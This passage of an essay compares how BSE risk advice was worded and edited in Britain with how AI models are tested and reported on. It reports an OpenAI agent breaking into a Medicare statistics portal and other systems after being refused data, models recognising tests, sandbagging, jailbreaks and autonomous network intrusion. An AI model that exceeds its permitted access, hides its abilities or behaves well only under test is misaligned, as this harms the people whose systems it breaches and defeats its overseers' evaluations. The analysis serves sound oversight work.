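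Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 a month after the August report without giving it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. A White House request explains this better than retaliation for an embarrassing report, although the timing fits retaliation. The White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them, and OpenAI had no Mythos report to retaliate for. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that an official told Politico the reason was that "they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models.

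Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came out on 22 September. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had changed its mind. The new position, as the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes it, allows American developers to give Britain early access without getting into trouble at home, but doesn't require them to.

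Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two news reports. Mythos 5.1 had already been released without British testing by 9 September, so the gap lasted at least a month. In that time the two companies released some of their most capable models, and the institute could do little except wait.

None of this settles whether dependence makes testers more lenient. The best evidence comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) compared the usual arrangement, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor, with one in which auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then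 polluted less. UK AISI takes no fees from AI companies and employs scientists with reputations of their own, so the effect on it should be weaker, but it still needs access to each company's next model, which only that company can provide.

Independent researchers are more exposed to developers' control. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that developers may favour research that poses less of a commercial threat, and that people who test a model for faults can lose their accounts when developers enforce their terms of service.

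### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health statistics agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

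The later events are unusually well documented because a senator got almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out by date. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff found the email during a daily check the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the break-in nine days after the email arrived.

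The Australian institute learned of the break-in 92 days after it happened. For the first 54 days, OpenAI seems not to have known about it. For the next 29, OpenAI knew but had not told Australia. The government was responsible for the last nine days of delay. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), and the 29 days are hard to excuse. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, and its acknowledgement that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Early in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister, who recalled that Altman did not mention the break-in, though Altman may not have known about it.

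The 54 days are more worrying in some ways. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found the Medicare incident only while reviewing billions of earlier runs afterwards. Without the Hugging Face incident, it might not have looked. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the agent may have compromised three other government systems.

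The Australian institute was in a similar position to Acheson in 1988. It was the public body best placed to understand an AI agent that breaks into computers, but another part of its government had the facts first. The institute waited nine days for them, which is much better than Acheson's sixteen months.

### What the law can demand

Rules in Europe and two American states would give companies less control over the evidence. The rules differ, and only the European ones let officials test a model themselves.

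| | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Enforcement powers apply since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Can officials demand access to a model? | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident happened |
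| Protection for staff who speak out | The EU's general whistleblower law | Special protection for staff who handle the gravest risks | Mostly general labour law |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under the AI Act, the AI Office would normally start by asking a company for documents. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The company must then provide access, which may include source code. The office can also fine companies for giving incomplete or misleading information. It does not seem to have announced any compulsory evaluation or fine in its first four months with these powers. That could mean companies are cooperating, the office is being cautious, or cases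 are still under way.

California's law requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which testing before release can miss. Incident reports to the office are exempt from public records requests, and its first anonymised summary of them is not due until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much companies have reported.

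These laws would probably have done little about the Medicare breach. California's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or a catastrophe, except when a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An agent copying some files from a statistics portal would not seem to qualify. Any report would also have gone to Californian officials, who have no duty to warn Canberra.

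Even if the deadlines had applied, they would not have shortened the first 54 days, because companies' duties begin when they discover an incident. Counting from 12 August, California's fifteen-day deadline would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the email. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required one almost four weeks before the email. A rule requiring companies to monitor their internal agents might have led to an even earlier report. Australia's government, which plans AI safety legislation for 2027, could consider such a rule.

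Whistleblower rules can help when an employee knows that a company has evidence officials have not thought to ask for, as people in the feed trade did in 1988. California protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they reasonably believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that their employer has broken the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An employee who knew about the Medicare breach but thought it merely embarrassing would have had less protection.

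### What compulsory access would change

eWeek reported in August 2026 that Britain had announced no compulsory testing, though MPs have since identified the lack of a power to see models as a gap. Such a power would help most with ordinary refusals and late access. Under it, Google could not have waited until after release to hand over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a company could not respond to a critical report by withholding its next model. The institute could also ask for models that a company keeps for internal use, if Parliament wrote the law to cover them.

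It would do less about September's gap. Parliament could stop a company from selling a model in Britain until UK AISI had tested it. But Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations, so a ban on British sales would have cost it little. And if the American government forbids a company to share a model abroad while the British government demands it, the company has to disobey one of them. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described the American government as already choosing in July who could use new frontier models. An agreement between the two governments would probably protect British access better than a British law could.

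Regulators also need enough staff and adequate methods to use their legal powers effectively. MAFF could legally enforce its feed ban, but its inspectors could not detect banned material in a sack of feed. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that public bodies in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI properly, so a regulator with twenty could demand everything a company has and still miss important information.

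Compelling people to hand over evidence can also make them less frank. Psychologists had interviewed Keith Meldrum, MAFF's former Chief Veterinary Officer, in 1993 about how ministers told the public about the risk. Farmers Weekly's *Meldrum withholds evidence from BSE Inquiry* reports that he refused to give the Inquiry the tape, saying that it contained very personal comments, and that the Inquiry could not force him. With legal powers it could have heard the tape. But Meldrum had agreed to speak only on condition of strict confidentiality, and he might have said nothing useful if he had expected a judge to listen. If AI companies are compelled to hand over evidence, they may likewise write less down, or give testers only what the law specifies, whereas now they sometimes explain how their safeguards work. A law could reduce this by punishing misleading answers, as the AI Act does, though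 it could not make engineers volunteer their suspicions.

A duty to share would have to bind public bodies as well as companies. Services Australia could have called the country's AI Safety Institute without OpenAI's permission, and Weybridge could have given Anderson its database without being blocked by farmers or renderers.

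## Writing an assessment that states its assumptions

The members of the Southwood Working Party knew they were short of evidence. None of the four specialised in BSE's family of diseases, the experiments that might have helped were years from finishing, and nobody had told them where all the parts of a slaughtered cow went. They still had to tell ministers how dangerous BSE was to people. Their February 1989 report remained the basis of government policy until March 1996.

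### What "remote" rested on

The Southwood Working Party wrote that the risk of transmission to humans appeared remote. It thought cattle would probably prove a "dead-end host", meaning the infection would go no further, and that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health. It added that if these judgements were wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

Their main reason was their belief that BSE had come from scrapie-infected sheep in cattle feed and so would probably be as harmless to people as scrapie seemed to be. This argument holds only if BSE came from scrapie, the agent kept its properties as it passed through cattle, and scrapie is actually harmless to people.

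Suppose a scientist in 1989 was 90 per cent sure of each of these assumptions and treated them as independent (the figures are invented). The chance that all three held would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. In the other 27 per cent of cases, the comparison with scrapie would give no guidance about people. If the scientist allowed a one in five chance that BSE was dangerous in those cases, the overall risk would be 0.27 × 0.2, or about 5 per cent, despite the scientist's confidence in each assumption.

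The second assumption was doubtful even then, because laboratory researchers had found that passing scrapie through a new species could change which species it could infect. The first now looks wrong, since the Inquiry concluded that BSE probably began in the 1970s from a new source, perhaps a genetic mutation, and not from scrapie. The Working Party also expected a total of 17,000 to 20,000 cases in cattle. That estimate made sense only if sheep were the main source of infection in feed, but feed was spreading the disease between cattle, and the total passed 180,000.

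The judgement that the risk was "remote" also depended on precautions that others had yet to complete. The members worried about vaccines and other injected medicines made with cattle material, and about people who handled carcasses at work. They passed these concerns to the medicines and workplace safety authorities and assumed that those bodies would deal with them. Readers of the published report could not tell that its conclusion depended on this assumption. In July 1989 Southwood wrote privately to David Tyrrell, who succeeded him as the government's leading adviser on BSE, that he had the danger of injections "very much in mind". Farmers Weekly's *Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989* adds that some vaccines and other medicines contained cattle serum until 1991.

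The advice on food was hard to reconcile with the conclusion. The Working Party wanted manufacturers to keep cattle offal out of baby food but asked for no such precaution for older children and adults. Infants might well be more susceptible, but readers could not tell from the report how large a risk had to be before a precaution was worthwhile.

Cost may have influenced the recommendations of Southwood's working party. Southwood told the Inquiry that before the group started work, MAFF's permanent secretary, Sir Derek Andrews, had said he hoped its recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews disputed this and said no record supported it, according to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998). Whoever was right, a scientist who leaves out a precaution because it seems too expensive should say so, or readers will assume it was unnecessary.

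Ministers weakened the warning about being wrong within weeks. Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, shows that they told the Commons on 10 March that the implications of an error would be "serious", rather than "extremely serious". The Lords heard the same version. A written answer on 26 May stated that the Working Party had "concluded that the risk of transmission to humans was remote", changing "appears" to "was". Southwood later complained in Times Higher Education of MAFF's "over-optimistic interpretation of scientific advice". The complaint is fair, but the Working Party had made such a reading easier by putting its conclusion in one sentence and the most important qualification in another.

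They could have given the same opinion as a conditional risk statement, which says that a risk is low only if named assumptions or precautions hold. Using only what they knew in February 1989, except for an invented probability, they might have written:

> We put the chance that people can catch BSE from food at between 1 and 10 per cent. This assumes that BSE affects people the same way scrapie affects sheep farmers and their customers, which nobody has tested. We also assume that cattle with symptoms are no longer used for food. Infected cattle that look healthy still are, including their brains. We give no assurance that injected medicines or work with carcasses are safe until the responsible authorities have acted on the concerns we sent them. The lack of human cases is very weak evidence of safety, because the disease may take ten years or more to appear. If we are wrong, the consequences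 will be extremely serious. We will reconsider at once if BSE appears in a species that scrapie is not known to infect.

An official could still quote half of the first sentence, but anyone who checked the original would see what had been left out. The last sentence would have made the cat diagnosed with spongiform encephalopathy in May 1990 a reason to reopen the assessment, without anyone first having to persuade others that a case in a cat mattered.

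If a statement this long was impractical for ministers, they could have used a shorter one, such as "The risk is probably low if BSE behaves like scrapie, but nobody has tested that." No author can list every assumption. The ones worth listing are those that, if false, would change what ministers or the public should do.

### Years without a human case

Ministers also relied on the absence of evidence. In mid-February 1989, just after receiving the Southwood report, the government told the Commons that there was "no evidence that the disease can be transmitted to humans". This was true, but it would very probably have been true even if beef had already infected a hundred people.

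Suppose 100 people caught the disease on the same day and their incubation periods follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows the usual bell curve. The median is 12 years and the geometric standard deviation is 1.5. About two-thirds of the patients then fall ill between 8 years (12 ÷ 1.5) and 18 years (12 × 1.5) after infection. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody in 1989 knew the real ones.

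The chance that one infected person has fallen ill by year t is Φ(ln(t/12) / ln 1.5), where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. After three years this is Φ(−3.42), or about 0.0003, so the chance that none of the 100 has fallen ill is (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰, or about 97 per cent. After five years the chance for one person rises to 0.0154, and the chance of no cases falls to 21 per cent.

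The result is sensitive to both the number of infections and the median:

| People infected | Median incubation | Chance of no case after 3 years | Chance of no case after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 years | 97% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 12 years | 4% | Almost 0 |
| 100 | 20 years | Over 99% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 20 years | 99% | 4% |

A few years without cases are stronger evidence against a large epidemic than against a small one, but only if the incubation period is roughly known. If the median incubation period were 20 years, even 10,000 infections would almost certainly have gone unnoticed for three years.

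The position in 1989 was worse than the table suggests. People's exposure to infected beef was spread over time, and the number of infected cattle was still rising, so much of the exposure was recent or still to come. The Edinburgh unit that watched for changes in CJD did not start work until 1990. Before then, a doctor who saw an early case might have mistaken it for ordinary CJD or another dementia. The phrase "no evidence" was misleading because it sounds like the result of a search, and hardly anyone had looked.

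### What 300 clean test runs show

People who test AI models face a similar problem when nothing goes wrong. Suppose testers run a model 300 times on tasks that might prompt dangerous behaviour and see none. If the runs are independent and the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.00994. If the failure rate were above 1 per cent, more than 95 per cent of such 300-run tests would therefore produce at least one failure. Statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, and dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of it.

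At a failure rate of one per cent, a model would fail 10,000 times in a million uses. The test does not show that the model fails this often, and the true rate may be zero. But testers would need about 3 million clean runs to support a claim of less than one failure in a million uses.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. If testers write 30 scenarios and run each ten times, the model may behave almost identically in all ten runs of a scenario. They then have closer to 30 observations than 300, and the upper bound rises to about 10 per cent. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. That saves money on sampling, but no number of runs can correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

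Even the 1 per cent bound applies only to uses that resemble the tests. If testers give a model ten-minute tasks and a company then lets it work unsupervised for two days, the bound does not cover that work. The bound also assumes that requests are chosen at random, whereas attackers keep trying until something works and then reuse it. In February 2026 UK AISI described an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks in the best defended systems. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, so a safeguard that failed in none of 300 ordinary tests could fail nearly every time against someone who had one.

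Companies usually report this kind of evidence in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model was "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol and that "we know this" from offline tests and from internal and external jailbreak testing. Naming the basis of this claim is useful, but offline tests don't involve real users, and readers can't tell from a comparison with an earlier model how often the safeguards fail.

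### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which regulators exposed in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers intended that deception, but a language model might learn to distinguish tests from real work without anybody intending it, because test scenarios are often tidier and more dramatic than ordinary tasks.

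Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well when it does. Only about 30 of the 300 clean runs then show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the upper bound is again about 10 per cent. If it recognises every test, the bound is 100 per cent, because the testers have learned nothing about how it behaves otherwise. Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test does not solve the problem, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

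Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, contains a good example of how to report a finding along with its limits. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined early versions of the model. It found no serious misbehaviour, but the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. A summary that said only "external testers found no serious misbehaviour" would have been accurate but badly misleading.

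Disguising tests is difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment in which it put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside a sealed environment on its own research platform. Despite the staff's first attempts to hide the clues, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its operator was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This suggests that testers should check whether an agent has recognised a test, and not assume that a realistic story has prevented it. It does not show that the agent behaved differently as a result of what it worked out.

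Assessors can check how far a result depends on the model recognising that it is being tested by interfering with the model's internal workings. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that misbehaviour increased in some cases after it suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests. An assessor who sees only the model's answers can't run this kind of experiment, and so can't report how much recognition affected the result.

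A model might also hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025, UK AISI tested ten ways of detecting it in a game where one team trained some models to underperform and another tried to identify them, but could not do so reliably. Briefly training a model on correct answers usually brought out the hidden ability, but it could also improve honest models, which made them hard to distinguish from sandbagging ones. Where sandbagging is possible, assessors should write "we did not get the model to do this" instead of "the model could not do this".

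### How readers interpret "remote"

An author may have a probability in mind and still fail to convey it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who led the analysts, what this meant. Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and the official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. He described this in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), which argues for fixing the meaning of such words.

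Readers often take words for small probabilities to mean much larger ones than the author intended. For *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines* (2004), Peter Knapp and colleagues told 120 people taking statins about possible side effects. One group read that pancreatitis was "rare", a word that European guidelines reserve for risks below one in a thousand. On average, they put the chance at 18 per cent. The other group saw the actual figure, 0.04 per cent, and put the chance at about 2 per cent, which was still too high but much closer.

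The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, has for years used a fixed scale to define its probability terms. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent, "unlikely" means no more than 33 per cent and "very unlikely" no more than 10 per cent. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), by David Budescu and colleagues, tested how samples of the public in 24 countries understood these terms in sentences from the panel's reports. People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. They interpreted them more accurately when the numerical range appeared beside the words in the sentence, so defining the terms in a table elsewhere in the report is evidently not enough.

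The panel also rates its confidence on a separate scale, based on how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. The Southwood report called the risk "remote" but had no such scale.

British intelligence analysts now use a scale on which a "remote chance" means no more than 5 per cent. The scale makes the phrase clearer, but the range still includes both one in twenty and one in a million. Those probabilities require very different precautions when a hazard could reach everyone who eats beef.

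These experiments complicate the usual story about BSE. If people generally exaggerate small probabilities expressed in words, "remote" on its own may have alarmed some listeners more than the scientists intended. But listeners usually heard it from ministers who also told them that beef was safe, and few experiments have tested that combination. The safest conclusion is that "remote" meant very different things to different people, and nobody could correct them because the scientists had never given a number.

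### The conditions in the Zero Energy report

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Earlier test networks contained a weakness for models to find, but nobody planted one in Zero Energy. Each model started with a computer on the network but no login details, and the testers told it only to gain control of the research department's Windows systems.

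*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. During the runs, the models did original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools.

The clean-run calculation also works for successes. Twelve successes in twelve attacks give a 95 per cent lower bound of about 78 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this particular network. The sample includes only one network, so repeating the attacks would not show how the model would do against a differently built one.

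UK AISI devoted much of its technical report to conditions of this sort, which Zorz (2026) details in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The conditions do not all push the result in the same direction.

| Condition of the test | Probable effect on the result |
|---|---|
| The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Exaggerates what an ordinary customer could do |
| Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to the attack | Exaggerates the danger to a well-defended company |
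| The testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials | Exaggerates it |
| A router error let the models pose as machines inside the network | Exaggerates it |
| The network was small and new, with no real users to trick and no old systems | Probably understates the danger to a typical company |
| The models worked without human help and on a limited budget | Understates what a skilled attacker with a model could do |
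| The network used no cloud services, unlike most companies today | Unclear |

The router error matters most for the claim that the network was hardened. The testers meant the models to break into the outward-facing machines first, but the error let the models skip that step. Only a repeat with the router fixed would show how much the error helped them. UK AISI deserves credit for publishing its mistake, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also lists the missing safeguards beside the main result, where a hurried reader will see them. The Southwood report would have been much harder to misquote if the precautions it assumed had appeared beside its main conclusion.

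Some conditions were still left out as the news spread. Constantin's headline gives a time of five hours, which comes from a single run of 5 hours and 18 minutes, while the median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours. The NCSC titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and addressed it to all organisations. This is reasonable as advice, since a company loses far less by strengthening its defences unnecessarily than by failing to strengthen them when it should have, but it goes further than a test on one unusual network can prove.

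Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses, but that "the capabilities we observed did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This need not contradict UK AISI's finding, because UK AISI's network had a protective feature turned off and a faulty router. Irregular also limited its claim to what its staff had observed. Shortening it to "GPT-6 Astra cannot break into hardened networks" would make it inaccurate by dropping "we observed" and "fully".

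Limits on time and money may also explain some of these differences. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429, so a tester who stopped every run after one day would have recorded most of them as failures. UK AISI has shown more generally that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable an agent appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing. Testers who report that a model failed a task should therefore say when they stopped the run and whether the model was still making progress.

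### "No evidence" and "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's written policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. While GPT-6 Astra was still in preparation, OpenAI wrote that early test results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time".

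"Cannot rule out" and "no evidence" can describe the same state of knowledge. After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can truthfully write "we found no evidence of failures" or "we cannot rule out one failure in every hundred uses". The wording affects what people do. In *The directionality of verbal probability expressions*, Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun (1999) asked people whether a patient should try a new treatment. People gave the phrases "some possibility" and "quite uncertain" similar numerical probabilities, but most recommended the treatment if there was "some possibility" that it would help, and only a minority did if its success was "quite uncertain".

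OpenAI's phrase puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe, which is appropriate when a mistake could do great damage. By including "at this time", OpenAI also tells readers to expect a revision. But one can almost never rule anything out, so the phrase would fit a 2 per cent chance as well as a 90 per cent one. "Many" and "hardened" are also imprecise. OpenAI could have given a rough probability and named the test result that would settle the matter.

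OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and UK AISI said its results supported that rating for both models. Zero Energy is fairly good evidence for the second route to the threshold, because the models received only a goal and devised new techniques to reach it. It is weaker evidence for the first route, which requires success against many real systems.

### A checklist for the author

- State the question you were asked, and name the people, products or uses that your answer does not cover.
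- Put a number or a range beside every word such as "remote" or "unlikely", in the same sentence.
- Rate the strength of the evidence separately from the probability of harm.
- Attach to the conclusion any assumption whose failure would change what readers should do.
- For each precaution you rely on, say who has to take it and by when, and describe the risk until they have.
- If you write "no evidence", add who looked, for how long, and how likely they were to find the harm if it existed.
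- For a test with no failures, give the number of independent runs and the upper bound. Say how the test differed from real use and whether you checked if the model recognised it.
- For a task that a model failed, report the time and money you allowed and whether more would probably have helped.
- Sort the caveats by whether they make the danger look larger or smaller than it is.
- If you left out a precaution because of its cost, say so.
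- Describe the consequences of being wrong in the summary, at full strength.
- Name the observation that would change your mind, and set a date for looking again.
- Ask a colleague who did not work on the assessment to cut it to two sentences. If the main condition disappears, rewrite the conclusion.

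## Checking who edits the advice and who can publish it

Even a well-written assessment can lose its qualifications when other people edit it. SEAC's 1990 draft paper on beef safety for the Chief Medical Officer included two statements that would have been awkward for ministers. One was that the offal ban did not cover some edible offal in which scientists had, on rare occasions, found low levels of infection. The other was that no scientist could then give the absolute guarantee of safety for British beef that some people wanted.

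### What officials removed from SEAC's paper

Staff at MAFF and the Department of Health suggested changes to the draft. The MAFF official who later sent it to ministers told them that the "most potentially inflammatory pieces of drafting" had been removed. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone, who quote this note from the Inquiry's report, count both statements among the deletions. "Inflammatory" describes how readers might react, so a true sentence can be inflammatory.

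Losing the statement about the offal ban was more serious. The government was claiming that its controls kept all potentially contaminated material out of food, and SEAC's sentence contradicted this with a fact that shoppers could act on. The statement about guarantees was less informative, because no scientist can absolutely guarantee the safety of any food. But it would have been hard to reconcile with Agriculture Minister John Gummer's claim to the Commons on 7 June 1990 that there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe". SEAC had advised in May that nobody could justifiably say there was no risk to people.

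Asking departments to comment on a draft is normal. Officials knew more than SEAC about abattoirs and could correct its mistakes. But the paper was still SEAC's, so a reader would have taken the omission of gaps in the ban as the scientists' own judgement. If officials had commented in writing, and SEAC had published the comments with its replies, readers could have seen who wanted the sentences removed.

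The Inquiry also found that officials had tried to get soundbites from SEAC. A soundbite leaves little room for conditions but carries the authority of the whole committee. David Tyrrell, who chaired SEAC until 1995, told the Inquiry that the government had put pressure on scientists who called beef safe, according to Farmers Weekly's *Scientists pressured to proclaim British beef safe* (1998). He also complained of "a falsely reassuring picture" of how well the regulations worked. Inspectors who visited abattoirs unannounced in 1995 found 48 per cent of them breaking the offal rules. Advisers who have the wrong facts will write falsely reassuring advice even if no one edits it.

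In 1989, officials worried that a plain warning about cattle material in vaccines would put parents off vaccinating their children. Southwood accommodated them by playing down the danger in his published report.

Avoiding a vaccine scare was a much better reason for softening the text than protecting beef sales. After a scare in the 1970s about the whooping cough vaccine, the share of British children who received it fell from nearly 80 per cent to about 30 per cent, and large epidemics followed. But MPs who might have asked how quickly the medicines authorities were replacing the cattle material had no reason to think the matter was urgent. The report could at least have told them that a fuller, confidential assessment existed.

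### How advisers came to decide policy

The wording of advice mattered so much because ministers were using committees to make decisions as well as to supply facts. If a minister promises to do whatever the scientists recommend, the scientists know that calling something dangerous will lead to a ban, so they start to consider whether a ban is practical. If they think it isn't, they don't recommend one, and the minister tells Parliament that the experts saw no need, without anyone having openly decided that a ban would cost too much.

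The Southwood Working Party did not ask for a general ban on eating the brains of healthy-looking cattle. Southwood told *New Scientist* in 1996 that "we felt it was a no-goer" because MAFF already found the group's proposals "pretty revolutionary". This was a judgement about politics, in which Southwood, a zoologist, had no special expertise, but readers of the report read the omission as a judgement about risk.

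In *The politics of expert advice*, Millstone and Van Zwanenberg (2001) argue that the Working Party gave "spurious scientific legitimation" to decisions that ministers, the meat industry or the public might not otherwise have accepted. They think officials used it this way partly on purpose and partly unintentionally. The Working Party's advice could make policy stricter as well as laxer. In February 1988 MAFF's officials failed to persuade MacGregor to have sick cattle destroyed, but when the Working Party asked for the same thing in June, ministers agreed.

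Officials who choose a committee's members and its questions may not need to edit its conclusions. One MAFF official told the Inquiry that the key was "setting up the Committee, who is on it", and what it investigates. The government kept the Public Health Laboratory Service, which tracked new diseases in Britain, out of BSE policy altogether. The Chief Medical Officer for Wales recalled a fear that involving it would mean admitting a possible risk to people.

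The Inquiry drew up rules for advisory committees to prevent these problems. A department should work out what advice it needs and appoint the people best qualified to give it. Those people must declare any conflicts of interest. On policy questions, the committee should normally set out the options and their implications and let ministers choose. It should explain its reasons and uncertainties in terms a lay person can follow, and the public should be able to read this explanation. The department must also keep enough in-house expertise to judge the advice. MAFF and the Department of Health had accepted the Southwood report without properly examining its reasoning.

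SEAC had changed how it gave advice before the Inquiry reported. In 1997, when research raised the possibility of infection in tissue close to the bones, SEAC set out the consequences of several options and said which decisions were for ministers, who then banned the sale of beef on the bone. SEAC's first annual report, which accompanies Kerr (1998), *Letter from Gaynor Kerr to Dr R G Will*, includes the full texts of its statements, so readers could check them against ministers' accounts.

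### The Nutt case and the codes of practice

The government published a code of practice for scientific advisory committees in 2001 and revised it in 2007 and 2011, according to Research Professional News' *Government updates guidance for science advisory committees* (2011). Under the code, committees should not pursue unanimity if that would hide real differences of opinion. This gives members some grounds to refuse to endorse a single reassuring sentence.

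An Act of Parliament had established the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, but that did not protect its chair, the psychiatrist David Nutt. The Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him in October 2009, after Nutt had argued in a published lecture that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. Five other members resigned in protest. Lord Drayson, the science minister, criticised Johnson for not consulting him first, according to a press report reproduced in the Media Awareness Project's *Science Advisers Given Right To Dissent*.

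Johnson argued that nobody could both advise the government and campaign against its policy. He had a point, since ministers are entitled to reject advice, and a chair who keeps attacking their decision becomes difficult to work with. But Nutt was talking about how harmful drugs are, which the government had appointed him to advise on. If advisers can lose their posts for repeating such advice in public, most will keep quiet, and the public will hear about disagreements only when it suits a minister.

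Drayson drew up a set of rules in response, and the UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) came out the following March. Under the principles, advisers may discuss their advice publicly even when it conflicts with policy, subject to normal confidentiality. Ministers should not prejudge advice, and should explain publicly why they reject it. Neither side should undermine mutual trust, a requirement that a minister could easily use against another adviser like Nutt. Evan Harris, who had helped to write the principles, was still unhappy with the final version in 2011.

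The UK Parliament's *Report on independent scientific advice to government* (2009) records that MPs had wanted the principles to become part of the Ministerial Code. The 2010 edition of that code told ministers to have regard to them, and a ministerial statement carried by WiredGov described them as government policy. But they are not law, and no outside body enforces them. Under the complaints procedure in a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), an adviser complains to the department's chief scientific adviser, who can take a serious case to the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Ministers also take their complaints to the science minister. Everyone who receives these complaints works for the government. Under the Government Office for Science's *Code of practice for scientific advisory committees and councils* (2021), even a committee's questions about the code go first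 to the committee's own secretariat.

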